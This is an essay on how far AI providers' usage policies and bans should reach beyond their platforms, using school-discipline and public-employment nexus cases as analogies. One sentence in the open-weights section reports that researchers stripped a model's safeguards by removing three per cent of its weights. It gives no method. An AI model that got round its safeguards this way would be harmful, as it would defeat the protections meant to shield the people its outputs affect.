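# How far an AI provider's authority over use should extend beyond its own platform

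## What an AI company controls and what its terms claim

An AI provider is a company that offers users a model or an AI service and can grant or withdraw access to it. OpenAI provides ChatGPT, Google provides Gemini, and Anthropic provides Claude. Each publishes a usage policy listing permitted and forbidden uses, and its terms of service bind users to that policy. Much of what people do with these services happens outside the provider's platform. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a letter in the style of a law firm, demanding payment of an old debt, and the chatbot writes it. He copies the text into an email, adds the name of an invented firm, and sends it to an elderly neighbour who owes nothing. The provider ran the model and may have a record of the chat, but it did not see the email and will probably learn of the fraud only if somebody reports it.

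The letter is an output, meaning any text, image, audio, video or code that a model generates for a user. Sending it was off-platform use, which is anything people do with an output outside the service that generated it. Providers, users, regulators and courts have not agreed on how far a provider's authority over an output should extend once it leaves the service.

"Provider" is a safer word than "deployer" for the company that can switch off an account. People often call that company a deployer because it puts the system into service. But the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. An OpenAI customer, such as an insurance company that runs a customer chatbot on OpenAI's model, is a deployer under this definition.

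### Conduct outside the service

The harm from the false demand letter came from words the model had written. Providers also hear of outside conduct that contains no model output but explains what happened on the service. For example, a user might ask a chatbot about fertilisers, apparently for his garden, and have written on a public forum, under his own name, that he wants to blow up a building. Anyone who has read the forum posts will interpret the gardening questions differently.

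Other conduct has no link to the service. For example, a man who plans his meals with a chatbot might also cheat on his taxes or post racist abuse that he wrote himself. A provider that bans him for this is judging his character, since he did nothing wrong with the product.

Law and contract determine whether the provider may act on any of these users. Whether it should act depends on how bad the harm is, how good the evidence is, and what everyone else loses when a company looks into its users' lives, which are matters of judgement. It must act only if a legislature or a court has imposed a duty to do so. The answers can differ for the same person. A provider may be free to ban the tax cheat but have no good reason to, and no duty either way.

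Klyman (2024) reports in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that China's interim measures on generative AI, from July 2023, require providers to warn, restrict, suspend, or cut off users who break the law with their services. The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to its AI Office and to firms that build on the models, but Klyman found no duty to enforce those policies.

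A provider that decides to act has seven measures to choose from, which run roughly from mild to severe:

| Measure | What the provider does | Against the false demand letter |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Trains or filters the model so that it declines a request | Little use, because the request looks ordinary |
| Warning | Tells the user that he has broken the rules | Possible once somebody reports the letter |
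| Suspension | Closes or limits the account for a time | Buys time to look into the report |
| Ban | Withdraws access for good | Stops the next letter from this account |
| Lawsuit | Asks a court for damages or an order to stop | Needs a contract that the court will enforce |
| Public exposure | Publishes what the user did | May warn other victims, and is hard to take back after a mistake |
| Referral | Tells the police without an order to do so | Puts the fraud before people who can investigate it |

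The ranking is rough, since a ban can hurt a small firm that depends on the model more than a lawsuit it would win. But the measures do differ in kind above and below the middle of the table. Refusals, warnings, suspensions and bans affect access, which the provider controls, while a lawsuit, an exposure or a referral affects the rest of the person's life.

Refusal by the model is often the weakest way to stop misuse that happens off the provider's platform. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives the example of phishing, where a fraudster tricks people into handing over passwords or money. His email can look identical to an honest one, and no safeguard inside the model can then distinguish them, because the difference lies in what the sender does next.

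### What the rules already cover

Providers already have rules for what people do with output after copying it elsewhere. The enforcement page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives five examples of misuse that the company's automated systems and human reviewers look for. Three concern attempts to generate forbidden content, and a fourth concerns attacks on the security of Google's services. The fifth is "using generated content to engage in frauds, scams or other deceptive actions", which exactly describes the case of the man with the letter.

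Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also covers distribution, which mostly happens on other companies' services. Users may not generate or distribute content that, for instance, relates to child sexual abuse or facilitates terrorism or self-harm. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the post announcing this wording, Google said it was stating existing rules more simply, not adding new ones, so by its own account it had already claimed authority over distribution. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which governs a family of medical models, also makes developers answerable for other people. They must not "allow others to" use the models, or anything they derive from them, for forbidden purposes.

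OpenAI's rules also extend beyond its platform, though less openly. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from October 2025 until a revision in November 2026, prohibited using its services for threats, harassment or defamation. These bans have little meaning inside a private chat, because a threat needs a recipient and defamation needs an audience. The company also reserved the right to withhold access where it reasonably believed this necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else", which includes the neighbour with the false letter.

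OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) clarified the company's limits on using its outputs to train substitute models. Such training is also off-platform use, because it takes place on somebody else's computers, but here the provider is protecting its own business. That aim is worth distinguishing from protecting other people, because a company may claim authority over outputs to protect fraud victims in one paragraph of its terms and to protect its market share in the next.

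In 2024 Klyman collected the usage policies of 30 developers and sorted their bans into 127 categories. Misinformation and harassment were explicitly banned most often, in 26 policies each. Explicit bans on child harm appeared in 21, on political content in 9 and on weapons in 7. Anthropic named 69 categories, and the Technology Innovation Institute, the Emirati developer of the Falcon models, named 6. These counts measure wording more than reach, because Klyman recorded only the bans that developers spelled out, and all 30 also forbade content that violates the law. A developer that names few categories may therefore claim as much authority over a fraudster as one that names many. A few policies had very exact rules about conduct outside the service. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, told users not to post its model's text automatically on any public site where more than 100 people might see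 it.

Klyman found much less information about enforcement. Of 14 developers that had supplied transparency reports to researchers, 10 disclosed some general detail about how they enforced their policies, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether they gave reasons. Two years ago, Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. It now promises to notify users in the product or by email when it confirms a violation, and to offer an appeal if it restricts their account. After repeated violations, it can restrict a user's whole Google account, not only their access to the chatbot.

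A more recent study, *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat, as they stood on 6 November 2025, from the position of a consumer in the EU. Two annotators went through each service's documents with a list of 59 questions, and a team member with experience of legal terms settled their disagreements. All six companies made the user solely responsible for inputs and outputs, and liable for both. None accepted liability for outputs. All six reserved the right to suspend a user or end the contract over a violation, but none explained how serious a violation had to be for either.

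Pandit and colleagues object that users cannot carry this responsibility, because an output depends on the model and on hidden instructions that the provider adds to the prompt, and users control neither. The objection is strong when, for example, a model produces a passage that infringes copyright without the user's knowledge, but it is weak in the case of the man with the letter, because he chose to commit fraud.

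They also recommend that providers stop restricting how people use outputs that those people are responsible for. Taken literally, this would limit a provider's authority to its own service. But their main target is the ban on training models with outputs, which every company except DeepSeek imposed, and their argument applies much better to that ban than to restrictions on fraud. A provider that disclaims responsibility for a letter used in fraud can still refuse to write another.

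### Whether a court would enforce the rules

A company can easily claim authority over outputs. In an article they first circulated as a draft in 2024, Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that an American court would back the claim.

Software companies usually enforce conditions on use through copyright. A developer who owns a program can license it for non-commercial use only, and a competitor who copies it for business then infringes the copyright. This works only if a copyright exists. The US Copyright Office holds that a work needs a human author, and it compares a prompt to a client's instructions to a commissioned artist, except that the machine determines how to carry them out. If anyone has a copyright claim to the demand letter, it is the man who asked for it. Providers have also mostly given away any rights they might have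 had. OpenAI assigns to the user all its rights in an output, "if any".

The same problem affects a model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. An automated training process sets them, and US law gives no copyright in a procedure or a method of operation. A fair objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, although hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code, unlike weights, is translated from something a programmer wrote by hand.

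The provider's remaining source of authority is its contract with users. American courts generally hold users to a website's terms if the site gave them reasonable notice, and most large providers easily meet this requirement. The harder obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting or overlapping state law, which includes contract law. The Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, even where the material has no copyright protection. A claim survives only if it involves an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.

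Courts disagree on whether a contract supplies the extra element that keeps a claim from being preempted by federal copyright law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that it does, because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in 2022 in a case brought by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions into search results. It did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms, but the court treated this as a copyright claim in substance. In May 2024, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, rejected X's claims against Bright Data, which collected public posts from X and sold the data. X did not own its users' posts either. Alsup wrote that letting X control their copying by contract would "entrench its own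 private copyright system".

These rulings most affect terms against training rival models, which are almost entirely about copying. Rules against fraud or impersonation have less to do with copyright. Henderson and Lemley consider a hypothetical group that runs a disinformation campaign through the version of ChatGPT that needs no login. The group pastes in social media posts and posts the model's replies as answers to real people, and OpenAI sues for breach of contract. The group copied and displayed text that OpenAI does not own, which favours preemption, but OpenAI's complaint is about the purpose of the display, which may be the extra element. They think a court might well let the suit proceed on policy grounds, but that rules of this kind would also be at risk if other judges followed Alsup. A suit over the false demand letter looks somewhat safer because the complaint is entirely about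 deception.

Even a valid contract binds only the people who made it. The neighbour never accepted OpenAI's terms, and neither did a stranger who finds a fake image online and passes it on. Henderson and Lemley write, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." If the provider sued the man himself, it would have to show what it lost from the breach. That is difficult when it claims no ownership of the text and the money came from the neighbour's account.

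The federal law against hacking does not help either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person with lawful access to a computer does not break that law just by using that access for a forbidden purpose.

This is a forecast about American law. When Henderson and Lemley published, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over its use restrictions, though they had seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. They concede that courts, especially in the Seventh Circuit, could enforce some terms against a user who really did agree to them. They also suggest that a provider might prefer not to test its terms in court. AI companies train their models on other people's websites, whose owners increasingly forbid this in their own terms, and a win for the provider would help those owners enforce them. In Europe, a challenge to a provider's terms would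 more likely come from consumer law, under which a term can be unfair if it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. Pandit and colleagues think the terms they studied may well be unfair in this sense.

A provider's terms are most likely to be enforceable if they are highly specific and restrict conduct far removed from copying, so a ban on impersonating a real person should fare better than a ban on harmful content in general. Requiring users to click to accept the terms removes most doubt about whether they agreed. Requiring a login also helps, because claims against people who bypass a login are better tested in court than claims for breach of a usage policy.

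Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislatures forbid the misuse directly. A statute goes through a political process, whereas a company writes its terms alone and has more reason to enforce the ones that protect its market. Public authorities can already act in some cases. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified image models to make intimate pictures of people without their consent. But the First Amendment keeps American lawmakers from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a private company is free to prohibit.

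### Why a ban is the main sanction, and where it fails

A provider can ban a user without relying on any of this law, because it controls the computers that answer the user and can stop answering. It doesn't have to own the output, prove a loss or wait for a judge. It can ban a user for conduct that took place anywhere, provided it knows about the conduct. During the 2024 presidential primaries, a political action committee used OpenAI's model to build a "clone" of the candidate Dean Phillips that talked to voters. OpenAI banned the developer's account and cited its usage policies, as Henderson and Lemley recount. OpenAI had no direct power over the voters' conversations, but it could cut off the developer's access to the model.

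Providers therefore punish nearly every violation by restricting access, which is poorly suited to off-platform harm. A ban cannot recall a letter that has already been sent, and the user can try a new account or another company. The provider must also learn of the misuse first, and if nobody reports it, that means reading or scanning chats, which reduces users' privacy. Providers have begun to publish how often they ban users. They have wide freedom to do so, but the right to refuse a customer does not make every condition they place on service lawful.

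Everything so far assumes that the user needs an account. Some developers instead publish a model's weights as a file. Anyone who downloads it can run the model on their own machine without sending anything through the developer's servers, so the developer can't withdraw their access. Of the 30 developers in Klyman's study, 12 had released the weights of their main model.

When users have their own copy of a model's weights, the company is less able to rely on bans or on the model's refusals to prevent misuse. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards by cutting out three per cent of its weights, and a user with the file can do the same. The company still has its licence, but people often re-upload models with the licence altered or missing. In March 2023, Meta tried to have unofficial copies of its Llama model taken down from the web. Henderson and Lemley write that it gave up as the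 copies multiplied and people began to contest its requests.

Developers of downloadable models nonetheless forbid slightly more than other developers, on average 24.5 categories of use against 20. One of Klyman's explanations is that a ban has little downside for a developer that cannot enforce it. He still sees some value in the licences. Companies with cautious lawyers will probably obey them, and most individuals don't want to do what they forbid. The licences therefore have an effect, but on the users who worried the developer least.

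California's AI Transparency Act nevertheless relies on licences. Providers must make their systems capable of marking content as AI-generated, and their contracts must require licensees to preserve that capability. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will constrain anyone who already has the model weights and doesn't expect to be sued.

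Companies that store or run downloadable models for others can have some control over their use, even when the original developer has none. A cloud company that runs a model for customers can close their accounts. Sites that offer models for download have a narrower power, and *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how one of them came to use it. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a freely available language model on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, and used it to post there over 30,000 times. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models, which had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first proposed keeping the model online with more disclaimers and without the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. The staff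 eventually blocked access altogether, over the protest of a user who wrote that "a model is a tool", but anyone who had already downloaded the model still had a working copy.

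## How schools and employers judge conduct off their premises

The law lets an AI provider ban a user for almost anything he does elsewhere, so it offers little guidance on when the provider should. American public schools and employers have argued over a similar decision in court for more than fifty years. When a pupil posts something cruel from home, or a clerk commits a crime on a day off, the institution has to decide whether the conduct concerns it. Judges have mostly required a nexus, meaning a demonstrable link between the outside conduct and the institution's legitimate interests, but they disagree about how strong the link must be and what proves it.

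### Armbands in Des Moines

The main American test for pupils' speech comes from *Tinker v. Des Moines Independent Community School District* (1969), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a protest inside school. In December 1965, a group of adults and pupils in Des Moines, Iowa, planned to wear black armbands over the holiday season to protest the Vietnam War. The city's principals heard of the plan and agreed to suspend any pupil who refused to take an armband off. Mary Beth Tinker, 13, her brother John, 15, and Christopher Eckhardt, 16, wore theirs anyway. The schools sent them home, and they stayed away until after New Year's Day.

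The trial judge sided with the schools because they had feared a disturbance and he thought their fear reasonable. The Supreme Court reversed his decision. Justice Abe Fortas wrote that a school may not forbid pupils to express an opinion unless doing so would "materially and substantially interfere" with the discipline it needs to operate, or would invade the rights of others. Officials don't have to wait for trouble to start, but they need facts from which they could reasonably forecast it. The Des Moines officials had very few. Only a handful of the system's 18,000 pupils wore armbands. A few children made hostile remarks outside class, but nobody made threats or used violence on school premises.

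After the suspensions, officials explained the ban in a memorandum. They wrote that a former pupil had died in Vietnam, some of his friends were still at school, and a demonstration "might evolve into something which would be difficult to control". Fortas held that "undifferentiated fear or apprehension of disturbance" could not justify silencing anybody, since any unpopular opinion may start an argument. The schools had also let pupils wear campaign buttons and even the Iron Cross, a traditional symbol of Nazism, which suggested they objected to only one opinion.

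Fortas took the wording of the test from a federal appeals court that had decided two cases about "freedom buttons" on the same day in 1966. The court stopped one school from banning the buttons but let another keep its ban, because pupils wearing buttons there had harassed pupils without them. The buttons were equally political in both schools, so the rulings differed because of what the wearers had done.

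### A web page made at home

Fortas also wrote that the Constitution does not protect disruptive conduct "in class or out of it". He was discussing cafeterias and playing fields. Four decades later, in *Kowalski v. Berkeley County Schools* (2011), the Fourth Circuit used the phrase to help justify punishing a pupil for something she did on her home computer.

In her final year at a public high school in West Virginia, Kara Kowalski created a discussion group on the social network MySpace. A classmate said its name, S.A.S.H., stood for "Students Against Shay's Herpes". Kowalski invited about 100 people, and around two dozen pupils from her school joined. One of them uploaded doctored photographs of Shay N., with red dots on her face and a caption calling her a whore. Shay's parents complained to the school the next morning, and Shay went home because she did not want to sit in class with people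 who had mocked her. The school suspended Kowalski for ten days, later reduced to five, and barred her from most school events for 90 days.

Kowalski argued that the school had no power over off-campus speech. The judges answered that she had organised an attack on a classmate that was "sufficiently connected to the school environment". The victim and most of the group attended the same school, and one boy had joined the group from a school computer. In a passage quoted on the privacy law website TeachPrivacy, the judges accepted that a school's interest in off-campus speech must end somewhere, but they declined to say where because the connection in this case was strong enough to justify the school's action.

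NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, describes this nexus test as one of two that emerged in the lower courts. The other was based on reasonable foreseeability. Under the version Kowalski's school cited, a school could punish a post if there was a foreseeable risk that the post would reach the school and cause substantial disruption there. But almost anything a teenager posts may reach her school, since most of her friends go there. Without a demanding standard of disruption, a foreseeability test therefore lets a school police what its pupils post at home.

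### The cheerleader's Snapchat posts

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Pennsylvania, tried to draw a firm line in the case of B.L., a high school student who had failed to make the senior cheerleading squad and was offered a place on the junior one. That weekend, at a convenience store, she posted two pictures on Snapchat, where posts disappear after a set time. One showed her and a friend with raised middle fingers and the caption "Fuck school fuck softball fuck cheer fuck everything". About 250 friends could see the posts. At least one took pictures of them, which reached a coach through the coach's daughter. The coaches suspended B.L. from the junior squad for a year.

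The Third Circuit ruled for B.L., holding that *Tinker* does not apply to off-campus speech. It defined this as speech that is outside channels the school owns, operates or supervises and does not appear to carry the school's approval. The rule was clear, so a pupil would know that her Snapchat account was outside the school's usual authority. A principal would also have less reason to read it. But schools might have lost that authority over pupils who repeatedly harass a classmate online from home.

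In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L* (2021), eight of the nine justices agreed that the school had violated her rights, but they rejected the appeals court's rule. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a school's interests "remain significant in some off-campus circumstances". He gave examples drawn from the parties' briefs:

- serious bullying or harassment of particular people
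- threats against teachers or other pupils
- breaking rules on lessons, written papers, the use of computers or online school activities
- breaching the school's security devices, including material kept on its computers

Breyer would not say how long a complete list should be or how it might vary with a pupil's age. He described three features of off-campus speech that usually weaken the school's case. Parents are normally responsible for a child outside school, so the school rarely stands in their place. Rules on speech outside school, added to rules on speech in class, could cover everything a pupil says in 24 hours, leaving her nowhere to say what the school forbids. Schools also have an interest in protecting unpopular opinions, because they prepare children for life in a democracy. He added that a school would have a heavy burden to justify interfering with political or religious speech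 outside its programme.

B.L. had posted on a weekend, from her own phone, to her own friends, without naming the school or abusing any individual. The school had little evidence of disruption. Pupils had discussed the posts for five to ten minutes of an algebra class on a couple of days, and some cheerleaders were upset. When a lawyer asked a coach whether she had any other reason to expect disruption, she answered "No". Another coach testified that the posts had put out negativity that "could impact students in the school". Breyer treated this as the same undifferentiated fear that had failed to justify the school's discipline in the Des Moines case.

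Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the result but wanted a clearer account of where a school's authority comes from. He based it on what parents can reasonably have delegated by enrolling a child. They delegate authority over homework, online lessons and the journey to school, which extend the school day in time or space, but almost never over remarks on politics or religion that are not aimed at the school. He placed threats, mockery of teachers and hurtful remarks about other pupils between these two groups. He thought hurtful remarks about pupils were perhaps the hardest case, because "bullying" is difficult to define precisely enough for a rule about speech.

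Justice Clarence Thomas dissented. He would have followed nineteenth-century practice, under which a school could punish outside speech that had a direct and immediate tendency to harm the school. In one Vermont case, a pupil who had gone home for the day called his teacher "old" in front of other pupils, and the state's highest court upheld the teacher's right to discipline him. Thomas also complained that the majority said only that schools may regulate speech less often when it occurs off campus, and left everything else to later cases. He had a point about the lack of guidance. Although the district lost the case, its lawyer told Good Morning America that it had won "on the important issues".

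### Outrage is not the same as disruption

In 2022, two appeals courts applied the new guidance to pupils who had posted hateful material, and reached opposite results. In the Tenth Circuit's *C1.G v. Siegfried*, C.G., a Colorado pupil, photographed friends in a thrift store on a Friday evening as they tried on wigs and hats, including one that resembled a foreign military hat from the Second World War. He posted the picture on Snapchat with the caption "Me and the boys bout to exterminate the Jews". He deleted the post after a few hours and apologised, but a schoolmate had already taken a picture of it. The police visited him and found no threat, but the school expelled him for a year.

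The school offered emails from parents, press coverage and a discussion in one advisory period as evidence of substantial disruption. The judges found this insufficient. The timetable set advisory periods aside for such discussions, so using one did not disrupt anything. The judges also noted that C.G. had mentioned no weapon and had not directed his words at the school or its pupils. Because the case was at an early stage, the court accepted his account of the facts, and it found no basis in them for dismissing his claim.

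The Ninth Circuit's *Chen v. Albany Unified School District* (2022) concerned a private Instagram account that Cedric Epple, a pupil in California, shared with about 13 friends. He posted insults about classmates, many of them racist. He drew nooses around the necks of a Black pupil and her coach in one picture and placed a Black classmate beside a gorilla in another. Kevin Chen commented approvingly and sent Epple a photograph he had taken of a Black pupil in class without her permission. One follower eventually showed the posts to the girl pictured with a noose. Within a day or so, about ten pupils were crying and yelling at school, too upset to go to class. One girl missed several days, and her parents later withdrew her. The school expelled Epple and suspended Chen.

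The judges applied a nexus test with three considerations, which their court had devised two years before the cheerleader's case reached the Supreme Court:

- how much harm the speech caused or was likely to cause the school
- whether anyone could reasonably have foreseen that it would reach and affect the school
- how closely its content and context were related to the school

Epple objected that the account was private. The court replied that anyone can copy a post or show it to somebody else, so the victims were always likely to find out. He also argued that the school had allowed a heckler's veto, in which listeners can silence a speaker by reacting angrily enough. The court rejected this because he had targeted particular classmates and the school had a duty to protect them. It added that Epple himself had explained the posts as jokes for his friends, so he could not easily claim that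 the school had suppressed a political message.

The trial judge in Albany also had to decide which of the account's followers shared responsibility for it. Education Week (2017) reported that he upheld the suspensions of five pupils who had "liked" or otherwise approved of the racist posts. He did not treat knowing about the abuse as enough to deserve punishment, and threw out the suspensions of four pupils who had only followed the account or commented on posts that did not target anyone in particular, and of one who had only read some of it.

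The Second Circuit's *Leroy v. Livingston Manor Central School District* (2025) involved a stronger reaction than the Colorado case. In April 2021, a jury had just begun deliberating in the trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck. Case Leroy, a final-year pupil at a school in New York State, posted a picture of a friend kneeling on Leroy's neck, captioned "Cops got another". He testified that he had not noticed the resemblance until angry messages arrived. He took the post down after about seven minutes, but another pupil had already copied it and posted it elsewhere. The school received 23 emails, held an assembly of 15 to 20 minutes and supervised a nine-minute demonstration. It suspended Leroy for several weeks and barred him from sport, the senior trip and the prom.

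The appeals court ruled for Leroy. It thought the disruption was too small and came largely from other people's decisions, including the school's decision to call the assembly. The judges took the reports of frightened pupils more seriously. They held that a school may punish outside speech that threatens pupils' sense of security, even if the words fall short of a criminal threat, but may not punish outside speech for being offensive. The superintendent had written of deterring "similarly insensitive conduct", and nothing in the record suggested that he had punished Leroy to keep anybody safe.

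Judge Myrna Pérez agreed with the result but thought her colleagues were too quick to dismiss pupils' fear as mere offence. She wrote that a Black pupil might reasonably see the picture as racial harassment, especially at a school with a recent history of it. To protect speakers, she would let a school punish speech that frightens pupils only if the speaker was at fault, which would probably mean being at least reckless about its effect. This seems fairer to a careless teenager, though a principal would have to work out what the pupil was thinking.

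The judges in California and New York appear to disagree about intent because they considered different intentions. Epple meant to keep his abuse hidden, which did not make it less abusive. Leroy apparently did not mean to frighten anyone. The outcomes depended even more on whether there was an identifiable victim. Kowalski and Epple singled out classmates, who then missed school or were afraid to attend. The pupils in Colorado and New York offended many people, some of whom wrote to the schools, but the judges refused to treat the number of complaints as proof of harm to the schools' work.

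### When a public employer may dismiss someone for private conduct

US federal agencies have a nexus rule that applies to conduct of every kind, from speech to theft. By statute, they may remove or suspend an employee for misconduct only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". *Childress v. Dep't of the Treasury* defines a nexus as a "clear and direct relationship" between the reason for the punishment and either the employee's ability to do the job or another legitimate government interest. If the employee appeals against a major penalty, the agency must prove that the misconduct occurred, that there was a nexus, and that the penalty was reasonable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Civil Service Reform Act*.

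These appeals go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, or MSPB. The MSPB's *Connecting the Job and the Offense (“Nexus”)* describes three ways to prove a link with conduct off duty:

| Basis for the nexus | What the agency relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Conduct so egregious that the board presumes a link, unless the employee rebuts it | Sexual assault on a child |
| Work or trust | Evidence that the conduct damaged job performance, or managers' trust in the employee | Aggravated assault and petty theft by a woman who would have had chances to steal at work and about 200 people around her |
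| Mission | Evidence that the conduct interfered with the agency's purpose | Failure to pay taxes by an employee of the tax service |

Under the rule described in *Abrams v. United States Department of the Navy*, an employee can rebut the presumption for grave misconduct by showing that the service suffered no adverse effect. The agency must then produce evidence that it did. In the appeal of Darlene West, a federal employee, the MSPB found that the agency had proved off-duty misconduct but had not connected it to her work.

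*Doe v. Department of Justice*, which the MSPB recounts, is the best warning about vague standards. An employee had secretly filmed himself having sex with women. His agency assumed that this was a crime, egregious enough to presume a nexus to his job, but the filming was legal in the state where he did it. The board upheld his dismissal anyway because the conduct was "clearly dishonest". In 2009 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the board's decisions, sent the case back and told the board to apply a meaningful standard. The court said that a rule against dishonesty could cover a lie told to save a romance or cheating at a Friday night poker game. It said employees would not know which parts of their private lives their employer might investigate, and officials could use the rule to remove people for personal or political reasons. The court's objection is persuasive even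 though the employee had behaved appallingly.

Loss of trust is also open to abuse, because a manager can always say that he no longer trusts someone. The claim is more convincing when he can explain what the employee might do with her access to the workplace, as in the case of assault and theft. Hopkins (2025), in *Off-duty Conduct*, discusses a recent ruling about a criminal investigator at the Department of Education and finds that lost trust and bad publicity remain two of the main ways to establish a nexus. Publicity seems a poor reason by itself, because it depends on which cases journalists notice, and the Colorado judges refused to count news reports as disruption of a school.

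### Fitness to teach, and laws on private employers

California developed a more detailed test for teachers. In 1963 Marc Morrison, a public school teacher, had a brief sexual relationship with another male teacher. The relationship broke no law, and according to Quimbee, a publisher of case summaries, nobody had complained about his teaching. The State Board of Education still revoked his teaching diplomas for immoral and unprofessional conduct. The California Supreme Court ruled for him, four to three, in *Morrison v. State Board of Education* (1969). It held that the state had to show he was unfit to teach, and that disapproval of his private life was not enough.

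A summary at the head of the California Supreme Court decision lists what the board may consider. The list includes how likely the conduct was to harm pupils or colleagues, how serious that harm was likely to be, and whether the conduct is likely to happen again. The board may also consider how long ago the conduct took place, the teacher's motives, any extenuating or aggravating circumstances, and the type of teaching certificate. It may weigh how far punishment would damage the teacher's constitutional rights and discourage other teachers from using theirs.

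The California Supreme Court explained in a later case that it had insisted on fitness to teach because words such as "immoral" and "unprofessional" are so broad and vague that they might be unconstitutional if they stood alone. The *Morrison* factors can protect a teacher even after a criminal case. Jesus Rodriguez had taught in Los Angeles for 24 years when he exposed himself to an undercover police officer in a park, and he pleaded no contest to disturbing the peace. The school district's disciplinary commission found him unfit to teach. A trial judge applied the factors and disagreed, and the California Court of Appeal (2015) upheld that judgment. A list of factors makes a difference in cases like this, where many parents would probably have decided otherwise.

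Private employers generally have much more freedom. In nearly every American state, they may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, even if the conduct has no connection to the job. Some states limit this freedom. Colorado generally forbids employers to dismiss people for lawful activities outside working hours and off the premises, with exceptions for restrictions that relate to the person's job or are needed to avoid a conflict of interest. North Dakota has a similar law, with an exception for activities that directly conflict with the employer's essential business interests. New York protects a shorter list, which includes some political activities, legal recreation and the use of legal products such as tobacco.

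These laws reverse the usual rule by requiring an employer to find a connection between a worker's hobby and the job before punishing him for it, rather than requiring the worker to prove that the hobby is harmless. But the protection depends heavily on how terms are defined. In *Coats v. Dish Network* (2015), Colorado's highest court ruled against a man whose employer had dismissed him after a drug test. He used medical marijuana at home, as state law allowed, but the court held that his use was not "lawful" because federal law still prohibited it. In New York, an appeals court held in 1995 that dating a colleague did not count as recreation. A provider that promised to ignore "lawful" conduct outside its service would face a similar problem, because it would have users in many countries, whose laws differ far more than those of Colorado and the United States.

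### What carries over to an AI provider

The constitutional rulings do not apply directly to companies such as OpenAI or Google, because the First Amendment restricts only Congress and, through the Fourteenth, the states. In the armbands case, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an earlier judgment that the Fourteenth Amendment protects citizens against the state and "all of its creatures", including school boards. A private company does not become part of the state merely because many people speak through its service. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), the Ninth Circuit rejected a conservative video producer's free-speech claim against YouTube for this reason. A provider could therefore ban C.G. or Leroy for a tasteless post without violating their constitutional rights.

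The First Amendment can limit a ban if the government is behind it. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. A court that ordered a provider to cut off a user would also have to respect the First Amendment, as would a public university deciding whom to exclude from a chatbot it ran for students. When a private company bans a user on its own initiative, the school cases don't bind it, though it may adopt their reasoning.

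Some of those reasons are weaker for a chatbot. Children have to attend school, and Judge Pérez noted in the Second Circuit case that nearly 90 per cent of American pupils attend public schools, often because the alternatives cost too much. A person banned from ChatGPT can usually open an account with Claude or Gemini the same afternoon. A mistaken ban therefore does less damage, which is a reason to give providers more discretion than schools. That reason is weaker if Google closes a user's whole account, including his email, or if a small firm has built its product on one company's model. In such cases, it would be sensible to require providers to show that a penalty is reasonable, as the agencies must.

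Because users can easily leave, a provider also lacks one of a school's best reasons to act. Epple's victims had to share classrooms with him, and his school was responsible for their safety there. Chatbot users do not normally meet. The elderly neighbour who received the false demand letter may never have used a chatbot, so a provider that bans the sender is protecting an outsider. It can have good reasons to do that, but it cannot rely on the duty a school has to its own pupils.

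To apply a disruption test, a provider must also decide what counts as disruption to its service. A school can point to interrupted lessons, absent pupils and falling grades, but when a user commits fraud with a letter from ChatGPT, the service still works for everyone else. Attacks on the provider's computers would count as disruption, but they account for few of the harms that worry the public. Damage to the company's reputation is easier to find but also easier to abuse as a standard, because a provider that treated angry emails as disruption would end up banning the users whose opponents complained most.

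The federal test of an agency's mission does not require misconduct to interrupt daily work, but the MSPB notes that an agency can define the relevant mission as broadly as its own purpose or as narrowly as one employee's job. A company that says it exists to benefit humanity could connect almost any wrong to that mission, so the narrower definition is safer. The tax service, for example, has a special reason to care whether its staff pay their taxes, but a company has no such reason to care whether someone who uses its chatbot to plan meals cheats on his.

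The false demand letter is more closely linked to the provider, because the provider's own product was used to commit the fraud. It resembles the written papers and computer use on Breyer's list, which are school activities even when a pupil does them at home. The comparison is imperfect, since a pupil normally hands in the essay at school, while the fraudster never returns the letter to the provider. Still, the provider can explain how its service contributed to the harm and what another letter might do.

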